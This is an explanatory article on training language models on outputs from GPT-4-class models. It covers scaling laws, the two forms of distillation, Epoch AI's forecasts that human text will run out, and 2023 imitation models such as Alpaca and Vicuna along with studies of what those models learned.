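# Training language models on the outputs of GPT-4-class models, and whether data still limits AI progress

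## How language models use data, and what it means to train on another model's output

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from data, which for years was almost entirely human writing, such as web pages, books, computer code and encyclopedia articles. Since 2023 developers have also trained models on text generated by other, usually stronger, models. They did this at first because it was a cheap way to copy the behaviour of chatbots such as ChatGPT, and later because human writing looked likely to run out. How well this works and whether a lack of data still limits AI progress are separate questions, but both depend on how models learn from data.

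### Tokens, training and loss

Language models work on tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token and a rare word is several, so a token averages roughly three quarters of an English word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) converted a web corpus of 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, using a vocabulary of 50,257.

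Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. At each position in a very large corpus, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. One full pass through the corpus is an epoch. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is a poor assistant. It may follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

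Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, uses example questions with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers token by token. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, but the text is different and there is far less of it. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the newsletter Interconnects, puts the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model, at 20 billion tokens. Pretraining corpora run to trillions. Post-training can also include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and is rewarded for successful attempts.

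The loss measures how bad the predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The reported loss is the average over many tokens. A probability of 100% for the right token gives a loss of zero, and a loss of 1.97 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. Some papers instead report perplexity or bits per byte, which express the same error on other scales where lower is also better.

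### The scaling law, and why data can become a limit

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens each. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the measurements. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by training it on a limited amount of text.

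The constants in the original paper were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original curve-fitting had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

L = 1.8172 + 482/N^0.3478 + 2085/D^0.3658

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their theory, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model, the formula gives 1.817 for the unavoidable part, 0.081 for the size penalty and 0.075 for the data penalty, or about 1.97 in all. If a developer enlarges the model without adding text, the size penalty shrinks towards zero, but the data penalty stays at 0.075 however much computing hardware the developer uses.

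Hardware does set the budget, however. Processing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the adjustments afterwards takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, as Kaplan and colleagues reckoned it, so a whole training run costs

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the total number of operations, or FLOPs.

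A developer with a fixed C therefore has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens for each parameter. (Their faulty fit implied about 70, which contradicted their other two methods; the corrected constants bring it back to about 20.) If D = 20N, then N = D/20, and the cost becomes

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 D²

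For Chinchilla that is 0.3 × (1.4 trillion)², or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs. Because compute grows with the square of the data, 100 times the compute requires 10 times the data. The table applies this to two successive 100-fold increases in compute, using the corrected constants, and compares it with using the whole increase for a larger model while keeping the text at 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Balanced model and text | Loss above E, balanced | Loss above E, text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens |
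|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 7 trillion parameters, 140 trillion tokens | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The lower rows lie far outside the range of models used for the fit, so they are a rough guide at best. They still show the general pattern. Keeping the data fixed makes little difference to the loss at first, but later the loss almost stops falling.

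This worry was new in 2022. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that data requirements grow very slowly, as compute to the power 0.27, so 100 times the compute would require only about 3.5 times the text. Developers had built models accordingly. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Chinchilla, which was trained to test the newer rule, used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but was a quarter of the size and trained on more than four times the text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

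There are reasons to doubt that the 20-to-1 ratio always holds. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale. None of their runs got through a full epoch, so D in the formula means fresh text, and the formula doesn't cover the value of repeated text. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite work in which better data lowered the best ratio. Many developers deliberately use far more tokens per parameter. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Meta reportedly trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount. Such overtraining uses more compute than necessary to reach a given loss, but it yields a smaller model that is cheaper to run. It also requires more text than the formula suggests.

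### Two forms of distillation

If human text is limited or lacks the behaviour a developer wants, another model can generate training text. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The model that produces the outputs is called the teacher, and the model being trained is called the student. Distillation can refer to two different procedures.

In the original form of distillation, described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The researchers argued that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers also carry information. An image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still many times more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot, and the difference reflects how the classifier generalises. On a test of handwritten digits,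 a large network made 67 errors and a small one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities. In another experiment, the student saw no 3s during distillation, but it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after the researchers corrected one setting for how readily it guessed that digit.

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, carried the idea over to machine translation and added the other procedure. The teacher translates the training sentences, and the student then trains on those translations as if a person had written them. Suppose the question is "At what temperature does water boil at 3,000 metres?" and the answer has got as far as "about". A teacher might give 90 a probability of 70%, 89 a probability of 12% and 100 a probability of 3%. To match probabilities, the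 student minimises

−Σ q(k) log p(k)

where q(k) is the teacher's probability for token k, p(k) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. To learn from text, it minimises −log p("90") and gets no hint that 89 was a near miss and 100 a bad one. This is plain supervised fine-tuning with a machine as the author.

A teacher model's text carries less information than its word-by-word probabilities, but it can still train a student well. In Kim and Rush's experiments, training on the teacher's written output beat word-by-word matching for English-to-German translation and did about as well for Thai to English. They also point out that sampling from the teacher gives an estimate of its probabilities over whole answers, so a developer can recover some of the missing information by asking the same question many times. However, text mixes the teacher's decisions with its writing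 style. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on models that operate web browsers, found that small students perform significantly worse when they have to learn the teacher's style along with its choices.

Outsiders can normally get only the text a model produces. Matching probabilities token by token requires the teacher's full distribution and a shared tokenizer, meaning that both models cut text into the same tokens, and the strongest commercial models usually offer neither. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) names GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 as closed teachers of this kind. Customers reach such models through an API, which lets their software send a question and get an answer back. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, one such API returns probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary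 of many thousands, which would allow only partial matching at best. Even the text is incomplete for models that reason before they answer, because customers can get a summary of the reasoning but not the raw tokens, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide. Terms of service also usually forbid using outputs to build a competing model, although Interconnects reported no known action against any of the smaller developers who had done it.

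A laboratory that owns its teacher model doesn't have this problem. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes a method several laboratories now use, in which the student generates the text and the teacher's probabilities are used to score every token. The teachers are often no larger than the student. They are copies of the same base model, each with extra training in one field, such as mathematics or code.

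### What the training text looks like

The term "machine-written data" covers very different kinds of text. Here is the boiling-water question again, in four forms that recur in experiments since 2023.

| Form | Example of the text the student learns to predict |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | About 90 °C. |
| Answer with explanation | About 90 °C. Water boils when its vapour pressure equals the pressure of the air around it. Air pressure is lower at 3,000 metres than at sea level, so the water does not have to get as hot. |
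| Reasoning trace | At sea level it is 100 °C. The boiling point drops by roughly 1 °C for every 300 metres. 3,000 / 300 = 10, so 100 − 10 = 90. Check against La Paz, at about 3,600 metres: 3,600 / 300 = 12, which gives 88, and that is about right. So the answer is about 90 °C. |
| Rewritten web page | Why does pasta take longer to cook in a mountain hut? At 3,000 metres water boils at about 90 °C instead of 100 °C, so the pasta needs a few extra minutes. |

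The rewritten page might have begun as a hiker's blog post that read "made it to the hut (3000m!!), pasta took forever, water only gets to like 90 up here". A model then restated it as a clear question and answer. The fact came from a person and the model changed only its form, whereas in the other three rows the teacher supplied the content. Rewritten pages are mostly used in pretraining, by the billions, while the other forms are typically used for fine-tuning.

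They also differ in what a student can learn from them. The plain answer gives one fact to memorise. The explanation adds a reason, and the trace shows a procedure, including a check, that would work just as well for 4,500 metres. But the explanation and the trace are longer. The trace above is a toy example; according to OpenAI, real ones run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

### GPT-4-class teachers

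In 2023 and 2024 the teacher was usually GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, or another model at about that level. "GPT-4-class" then meant the best models that anyone outside a laboratory could use. They wrote fluent explanations and short working programs, and they answered without a long, separate stretch of reasoning first. Leading models are now far more capable. OpenAI announced 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4, and the company's sample code now uses GPT-6 Astra. Results from those two years therefore show what other models could learn from a GPT-4-class teacher, and they may be able to learn a good deal more from a stronger one.

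### Three kinds of shortage

People who call data a bottleneck often mean different things. The research organisation Forethought distinguishes three kinds of shortage in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). A shortage of quantity means the developer has too little of a kind of data it already holds, such as text like Wikipedia. A shortage of quality means the data demonstrates the right skill, but poorly. For example, a developer may have plenty of mathematics from web forums but few careful step-by-step solutions to hard problems. A shortage of coverage means the data doesn't demonstrate the skill at all. Forethought gives the example of financial modelling, where a corpus may contain many finished spreadsheets but no record of how an analyst built one.

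The scaling law deals only with quantity, since D is the number of tokens, whether they come from spam or a textbook. The loss wouldn't reveal a coverage gap either, because a model can predict the web very well and still be unable to do something that nobody has written down. A teacher model can produce as many tokens as a developer will pay for, but they ease a shortage of quantity only to the extent that the student learns from them what it would have learned from new human writing. Machine-written text looks more promising for improving quality, because a GPT-4-class model could already tidy up text and explain things. Coverage is harder to improve, since a teacher cannot demonstrate a skill it lacks.

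## 2022 to 2024: The forecast that human-written text would run out

The amount of text on the web grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially, according to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025). Since balanced training needs ten times the text for every hundredfold increase in compute, developers would at some point need more text than people have written. The best-known forecast of when this would happen comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks and forecasts AI development. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) moved the median date to 2028 in a rewritten version.

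The forecast compares the stock of usable human text on the public web with the amount that the largest training runs use. Both figures are rough, and the stock is harder to estimate.

### Sizing the web

Nobody has a full count of the text on the web, so Villalobos and colleagues used Google's index as a stand-in. They chose 100 words, ranging from common to rare, and looked up how many results Google reported for each. They took the share of pages containing each word from a large sample of web pages. If a word appears on one page in a thousand, for example, and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The median of the 100 estimates was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

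An average page in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. The middle values give

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

A simulation that accounted for the uncertainty in each factor produced the published median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

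The page count is the weakest part of the estimate. The researchers took their numbers from Google's interface for software developers, and the ordinary search page shows counts about half as large. Google's index also seems not to have grown in a decade, although the web surely has. Google may be capping the index, or the method may miss growth outside Western countries. As a cross-check, the researchers estimated that internet users upload between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens a year, which adds up to about 3,100 trillion over the life of the internet. That total includes closed platforms such as Facebook, so it is an upper limit for the indexed web. The estimate of 510 trillion tokens for the indexed web is therefore plausible, though an error of a factor of two or three would not be surprising.

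Much of this text is spam, boilerplate or otherwise poor. Other researchers had found that models did best when trained on a heavily filtered portion of the web. Villalobos and colleagues judged from this that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without a significant loss of performance. Taking a fifth as the middle of that range leaves about 100 trillion tokens.

### What repeated text is worth

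Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Until 2023 most large language models had made a single pass through their corpus, and some researchers advised against more. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure what extra passes add. The largest had about 9 billion parameters, and some runs went through their text as many as 1,500 times. The researchers then replaced D in the scaling law, the number of training tokens, with an effective number, D′:

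D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens. R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, so four epochs means R = 3. R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, and it was about 15 in the experiments.

Suppose a developer has 100 trillion unique tokens and trains on them for four epochs. In trillions of tokens,

D′ = 100 + 100 × 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15)) = 100 + 1,500 × 0.181 ≈ 372

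The model has processed 400 trillion tokens and learned about as much as it would have from 372 trillion fresh ones. For 16 epochs, R = 15 and

D′ = 100 + 100 × 15 × (1 − e^(−15/15)) = 100 + 1,500 × 0.632 ≈ 1,048

Here the model has processed 1,600 trillion tokens but gained only as much as it would from 1,048 trillion unique tokens, or about two thirds as many. Training for 64 epochs would take four times as much compute and raise D′ only to about 1,578 trillion. D′ can never exceed 16 times the unique text, however long the training lasts.

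A direct comparison also supports the four-epoch result. Muennighoff and colleagues trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters once on 178 billion tokens, and another of the same size four times on 44 billion. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. The formula underestimates the harm from heavy repetition, because it does not allow for loss rising partway through training, as it did in runs of 44 epochs. The formula also applies only to repeating a whole corpus. Earlier work that the researchers cite found that repeating just 0.1% of the data 100 times did significant damage.

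The researchers also found that, with limited text, extra compute helped more when most of it went into further passes over the data and less into a larger model. With 25 billion unique tokens, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla rule recommends reached a lower loss when trained for more epochs. They could also replace up to half of the English text with Python code without hurting scores on language tasks. They estimated that doubling a corpus with code and then training on it for four epochs would give eight times the training tokens with almost no loss in quality.

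This evidence comes from training runs of at most 900 billion tokens, and Villalobos and colleagues had to assume that it holds for corpora hundreds of times larger. They estimated that repetition could multiply the effective size of a dataset by at most 3 to 15 times, then lowered the upper figure to 5 because developers rarely make more than four passes over their data. Multiplying 100 trillion tokens by 3 gives their headline estimate of 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

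The 300 trillion tokens already include repetition. They represent only about 100 trillion distinct tokens, each used a little over three times. Anyone who argues that developers could train on the 300 trillion four times is counting the gain from repetition twice.

These adjustments explain why the first forecast was much more pessimistic. In 2022 the researchers estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that roughly half of it had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages, which are far more plentiful, could work better than curated text. According to Villalobos and colleagues, that finding multiplied the estimate by five, and the work on repetition multiplied it by another two to five.

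### When demand would catch up

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand for text in two ways. The first extends the past growth of training sets. Across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, and the largest in 2024 contained around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, a training set would reach 300 trillion tokens in just under four years.

The second projection starts from compute. The researchers took an earlier forecast of the largest training run that developers could afford in each year and converted it into text with

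D = √(20C/6)

which is the earlier rule for balanced training, C = 0.3 D², turned round. The two projections agree until about 2030. After that the compute-based one slows, because money, chips and electricity are all limited. The final forecast gives them equal weight and lets the stock of text grow by up to 10% a year. Demand overtakes the stock in 2028 at the median, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

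The revision raised the estimated stock about thirtyfold, from 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, but delayed that date by only four years. The date depends just as much on how fast demand grows. Epoch AI estimates on another page that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, rather than 2.4-fold. At that rate, demand would reach 300 trillion tokens more than a year sooner from the same start in 2024.

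The researchers also reckoned that the stock would be enough for a balanced training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs. The rule gives

D = √(5 × 10²⁸ / 0.3) ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁴

or roughly 400 trillion tokens. This is a third more than the headline figure, but it matches the stock that the researchers show at the crossing point in 2028. A stock of exactly 300 trillion would allow 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOPs. Because compute grows with the square of the text, the 90% interval for the stock, which spans a factor of ten, becomes a factor of 100 in compute, from 3 × 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁹. That sounds hopelessly vague, but Epoch AI finds that the compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace developers cover a factor of 100 in less than three years.

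Everything so far assumes balanced training, but many developers overtrain. Overtraining by a factor of 5 means using 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20. Training on the same amount of text then takes a fifth of the compute, so developers can use up the stock sooner. The table applies the rule to a stock of 300 trillion tokens and adds the dates from Villalobos and colleagues.

| Overtraining | Tokens per parameter | Model size at 300 trillion tokens | Compute needed (FLOPs) | Forecast date |
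|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 trillion parameters | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 2028 |
| 5 times | 100 | 3 trillion parameters | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 2027 |
| 100 times | 2,000 | 150 billion parameters | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 2025 |

The factor of 100 came from a simple model of a developer's profits, in which cheaper and better models attract more customers. Under some assumptions about those customers, extreme overtraining is profitable. Meta had overtrained its smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, by nearly a factor of 100. But it had overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version only about tenfold, and Villalobos and colleagues noted that developers tend to overtrain their largest models less because of the expense. The 2025 date would therefore hold only if developers overtrained their largest models about as much as Meta had overtrained its smallest.

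The researchers expected progress to continue for a while after the text ran out, because developers could keep enlarging their models while the amount of text stayed fixed. According to the scaling law, this could match the gain from up to another hundredfold increase in balanced compute, although it would take 100 to 1,000 times as much actual compute. The researchers thought it might sustain three to six more years of slowing progress before a plateau.

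The researchers were less hopeful about finding more human text. Closed platforms and messaging apps may each hold around a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens. Using all of it would delay the date when text runs out by only about a year and a half, and would seriously breach users' privacy. The text also belongs to rival companies, so no single developer is likely to get it all. Paying people to write would be even less practical, since ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The researchers saw more promise in machine-written text, other kinds of data and more efficient training, and expected some combination of these to get developers past the limit.

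### The "data wall" argument of 2024

The revised forecast came out in June 2024, after months of news stories about laboratories running short of data. In PBS News' *AI gold rush for chatbot training data* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu, one of the forecasters, compared the situation to a gold rush that depletes a finite resource. A year earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had estimated only a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall scaling.

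Nathan Lambert argued in *We aren’t running out of training data*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, that only open data, which anyone can download and use, was running out. He agreed that no large areas of the textual web were left to scrape, but said the biggest companies could buy text or generate it. At OpenAI's public prices, a trillion tokens written by GPT-4o would have cost about $7.5 million, which Lambert guessed was 10 to 100 times cheaper than buying data. He thought the stories had overlooked smaller companies, which would find it harder to pay for data. Reddit's data was rumoured to cost about $60 million a year, roughly as much as a cluster of 2,000 to 5,000 leading Nvidia chips.

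Lambert also pointed to record spending on data centres as a sign that executives did not expect progress to stall. This is the weaker part of the case, because spending shows only what executives believed, and they can be wrong. The price of generated text is also limited evidence, since, as Lambert acknowledged, a model may not learn anything useful from that text. The distinction between text that exists and text that a particular developer can get is more useful, and the forecast did not cover it.

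The most quoted statement of the pessimistic view came that December from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, in a talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Sutskever said pretraining as the field knew it would "unquestionably end" because compute was growing and data was not: "we have but one internet". Reuters covered the talk in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (Dastin, 2024). Benzinga's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Rings Alarm Bells* reports that Sutskever also called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and said the field had reached "peak data".

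The comparison with fossil fuel is only partly right, because developers can reuse text but not burned oil. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"* suggested that Sutskever probably meant the knowledge in the text, which copying doesn't increase. Muennighoff and colleagues had in effect measured the limits of reuse. Three more passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, but after about 15 there is little left to learn from it.

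"Peak data" was also a stronger claim than the forecast supports. Llama 3's training set was among the largest disclosed by then, but its 15 trillion tokens were roughly a seventh of the 100 trillion distinct tokens that Villalobos and colleagues thought usable. Sutskever could still have been right if the leading laboratories had far larger corpora than anyone had disclosed, or if much less of the web was worth using. In his talk, as reported, he did not say which was the case, but he named AI agents, synthetic data and more computation at the time a model answers as the ways forward he expected. Measurements of leading models give better evidence than either side had in 2024 on whether a lack of data has held developers back.

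### Access to text since the forecast

The 2024 forecast was still in use in August 2026, when *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cited Epoch AI as saying that the world could run out of high-quality public text within six years. That matches the latest date in the forecast's range.

It is harder to say how much text the newest models use, because leading developers often haven't disclosed it. OpenAI did not report the size of GPT-4's training set, and Google did not report Gemini Ultra's. Villalobos and colleagues inferred about 13 trillion tokens from the models' estimated compute. In 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. By the same method, Grok 4 would have used roughly 41 trillion tokens if all that compute had gone into balanced pretraining. Overtraining would raise the figure, and compute spent on post-training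 would lower it. The forecast was that text would run out at about 100 times the compute of this run.

Some human-written text has also become harder to collect. Between 2023 and 2024, website owners blocked AI companies from 25% of high-quality data sources, according to a Benzinga report on a study by the Data Provenance Initiative, which audits AI training sets. Owners usually use a file called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers to stay away. Crawlers can ignore the request, and it doesn't affect copies that companies made earlier. New companies therefore lose more than those with old archives, though every company that complies loses access to newer text on those sites.

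If every developer lost a quarter of the stock of text, the forecast date would come only about four months earlier, because demand was growing so quickly. Blocking by websites matters more for data quality, because sites with careful, current writing are the hardest to replace.

Companies can also buy text. In 2024, OpenAI and Google were racing to secure good sources and sometimes paying for them, PBS News reported. The sellers included Reddit, news agencies and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects suspected that the buyers mainly wanted to avoid lawsuits, rather than to get the data. Reddit made up just 3.4% of Dolma, an open corpus meant to resemble what the industry uses.

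Companies can buy books without negotiating a licence. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. In June 2025 a US federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that this scanning and the training that followed were fair use, but that the company had no right to build a library from pirated copies. The books in one collection average about 140,000 tokens each, based on figures from Villalobos and colleagues. At that length, a million books would provide 0.14 trillion tokens, less than 1% of the 15 trillion in Llama 3's training set. Buying books on this scale therefore does little to relieve a shortage of text, and makes more sense as a way to get long, edited writing that the open web lacks.

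### The shortage of Chinese-language text

The supply of text also differs greatly between languages, which a worldwide total does not show. Stan reported that by August 2026 Chinese experts were warning that a lack of good Chinese-language text could hold back the country's developers as much as American chip restrictions. The survey firm W3Techs puts Chinese at 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese. Much Chinese writing is on apps such as WeChat and Douyin, which do not share their data with outside developers. Publishers have also begun to add clauses that forbid AI training.

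W3Techs' figure of 1.3% probably overstates the shortage of Chinese text, because it measures the share of websites, and Chinese has a higher share of the text itself. Chinese makes up 5.2% of the data in Common Crawl and English 43.2%, according to Table.Media's *AI: How China's tech companies cope with poor data quality* (2024). If a fifth of the indexed web's 510 trillion raw tokens are worth keeping, a 1.3% share gives about 1.3 trillion tokens of usable Chinese, and a 5.2% share gives about 5.3 trillion. Either would be too little on its own for a training set the size of Llama 3's. But Chinese developers can also train on English, and much of what a model learns about mathematics or programming does not depend on the language. The shortage is likely to matter most for local knowledge, such as Chinese law, medicine or everyday life.

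The Chinese government has responded with a plan for national datasets. Jiang (2026), in *The world faces an AI data crunch*, reported in June that the plan was meant to support a wider policy of bringing AI into industry. It runs to 2028 and covers fields such as manufacturing, energy, healthcare and finance. Chen (2026), in *Why data may become China’s most durable advantage in the AI race*, described Chinese-language data as a "more winnable" arena for China at a time of American technology restrictions.

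China had built about 120,000 high-quality datasets by the end of June 2026, according to *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Together they held more than 1,565 petabytes, over 60% more than three months earlier. At four bytes per token, that much plain text would be more than 700 times the size of the indexed web, so most of the data must be something else, such as images, video or readings from machines. Such data could help a model that inspects factory parts or reads medical scans, but it would do little for a developer who needs more good writing in Chinese.

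## 2023: Small models trained on ChatGPT and GPT-4 answers

The first developers to train chatbots on a stronger model's answers had enough web text but too few example answers. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. University groups could afford to fine-tune the smaller ones, but turning a base model into an assistant required a large set of example answers. OpenAI had paid people to write and rank such answers for its own models, which could now write new ones for less than a cent each.

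### Alpaca, Vicuna and the first GPT-4 student

Stanford's *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) provided the recipe that others copied. The team took 175 human-written instructions, each with an answer, and gave them as examples to text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, which generated 52,000 new instructions and answered them. These cost less than $500 to generate. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips and cost less than $100.

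Five of the researchers then compared Alpaca's answers with its teacher's without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89, a small sample that is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 43% to 58%. The result still surprised the researchers, who also listed the model's faults. Alpaca made things up more often than its teacher, and it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital in 1974.

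LMSYS, a group led from the University of California, Berkeley, trained *Vicuna* (2023) on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a website called ShareGPT. LMSYS got this data almost free because users had written the prompts and OpenAI had paid for the replies. Most of the replies must have come from GPT-3.5, since GPT-4 had been out for only two weeks when Vicuna appeared. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300.

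For the test, GPT-4 graded each answer to 80 questions out of 10. Vicuna's total was 638 against ChatGPT's 693, or 92%, and the announcement advertised "90%* ChatGPT quality", with a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The percentage is also less impressive than it looks, because even the untuned 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which often ignores instructions, earned 74% of Vicuna's score when GPT-4 compared the two (513 points against 694).

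A week later, Peng, Li and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 as the teacher for the first time in *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*. They kept Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and replaced only the answers, so comparing their model with Alpaca is a fair test of what a better teacher adds. Crowd workers compared the two models on 252 instructions. They preferred the GPT-4-trained model for helpfulness 54% of the time and Alpaca 20%. Most votes on honesty, which covered whether the information was true, were ties, and Alpaca came out slightly ahead.

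| | Alpaca | Vicuna | LLaMA tuned on GPT-4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 7 and 13 billion | LLaMA, 7 billion |
| Source of the prompts | text-davinci-003, from 175 human examples | ChatGPT users | Alpaca's set |
| Teacher | text-davinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | ChatGPT (mostly GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
| Training examples | 52,000 answers | 70,000 conversations | 52,000 answers |
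| Main test | Five of its authors, 179 comparisons | GPT-4's scores on 80 questions | Crowd workers, 252 instructions |

The crowd workers also rated the model trained on GPT-4's answers about level with GPT-4 itself, although GPT-4's own ratings still showed a gap. Peng and colleagues also measured how closely the wording of each answer matched a reference answer. Alpaca scored higher than both the new model and GPT-4 on this test, though it was hardly the better model. GPT-4 tends to add chatty wording to short answers, which lowers the score, and the model trained on its answers did the same.

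### The test that separated ratings from ability

These results encouraged a belief that companies such as OpenAI would soon have no advantage over free models. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, first circulated in May 2023. They trained student models on ChatGPT's answers, separately varying the amount of data and the quality of the base model.

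The researchers trained GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The training set combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. The researchers drew subsets of 0.3 million to 150 million tokens and trained for one epoch on each.

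About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority rating counted. By this measure, the best student's answers were equal to or better than ChatGPT's about 70% of the time. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends, though they favoured ChatGPT somewhat more.

The student models were also tested on four benchmarks with checkable answers, namely MMLU (the exam-style test), Natural Questions (short facts), HumanEval (short programs) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Broad training on ChatGPT's conversations did not improve the 13-billion-parameter model on any of them, and some scores fell as the training set grew. The ratings also stopped rising early, so most of the 150 million tokens improved neither the ratings nor the benchmark scores.

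A better base model raised the ratings and all four benchmark scores. On Natural Questions, for example, the chat-trained student with 7 billion parameters got 10% right and the one with 13 billion got 15%, compared with 17% and 20% for the same models before tuning. GPT-2 differs from LLaMA in more than size, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of parameter count. But Gudibande and colleagues used size as a stand-in for the quality of the base model, and they advised improving pretraining instead of collecting more of ChatGPT's answers.

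The choice of prompts shown to crowd workers may have widened the gap between their ratings and the scores. The researchers had excluded every programming prompt because crowd workers could not check the answers reliably. That was sensible, but it removed some of the questions on which a weak student model's errors would have been easiest to detect.

### Why style is quicker to learn than knowledge

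To see what the student models had learned, the researchers measured how closely the student models' answers resembled ChatGPT's in form. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so they also compared one ChatGPT answer with another to get a rough upper limit on the resemblance.

| Similarity to a ChatGPT answer | Untuned LLaMA | Student, 20 million tokens | Student, 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
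|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a list when ChatGPT's does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Contains a summary paragraph when ChatGPT's does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

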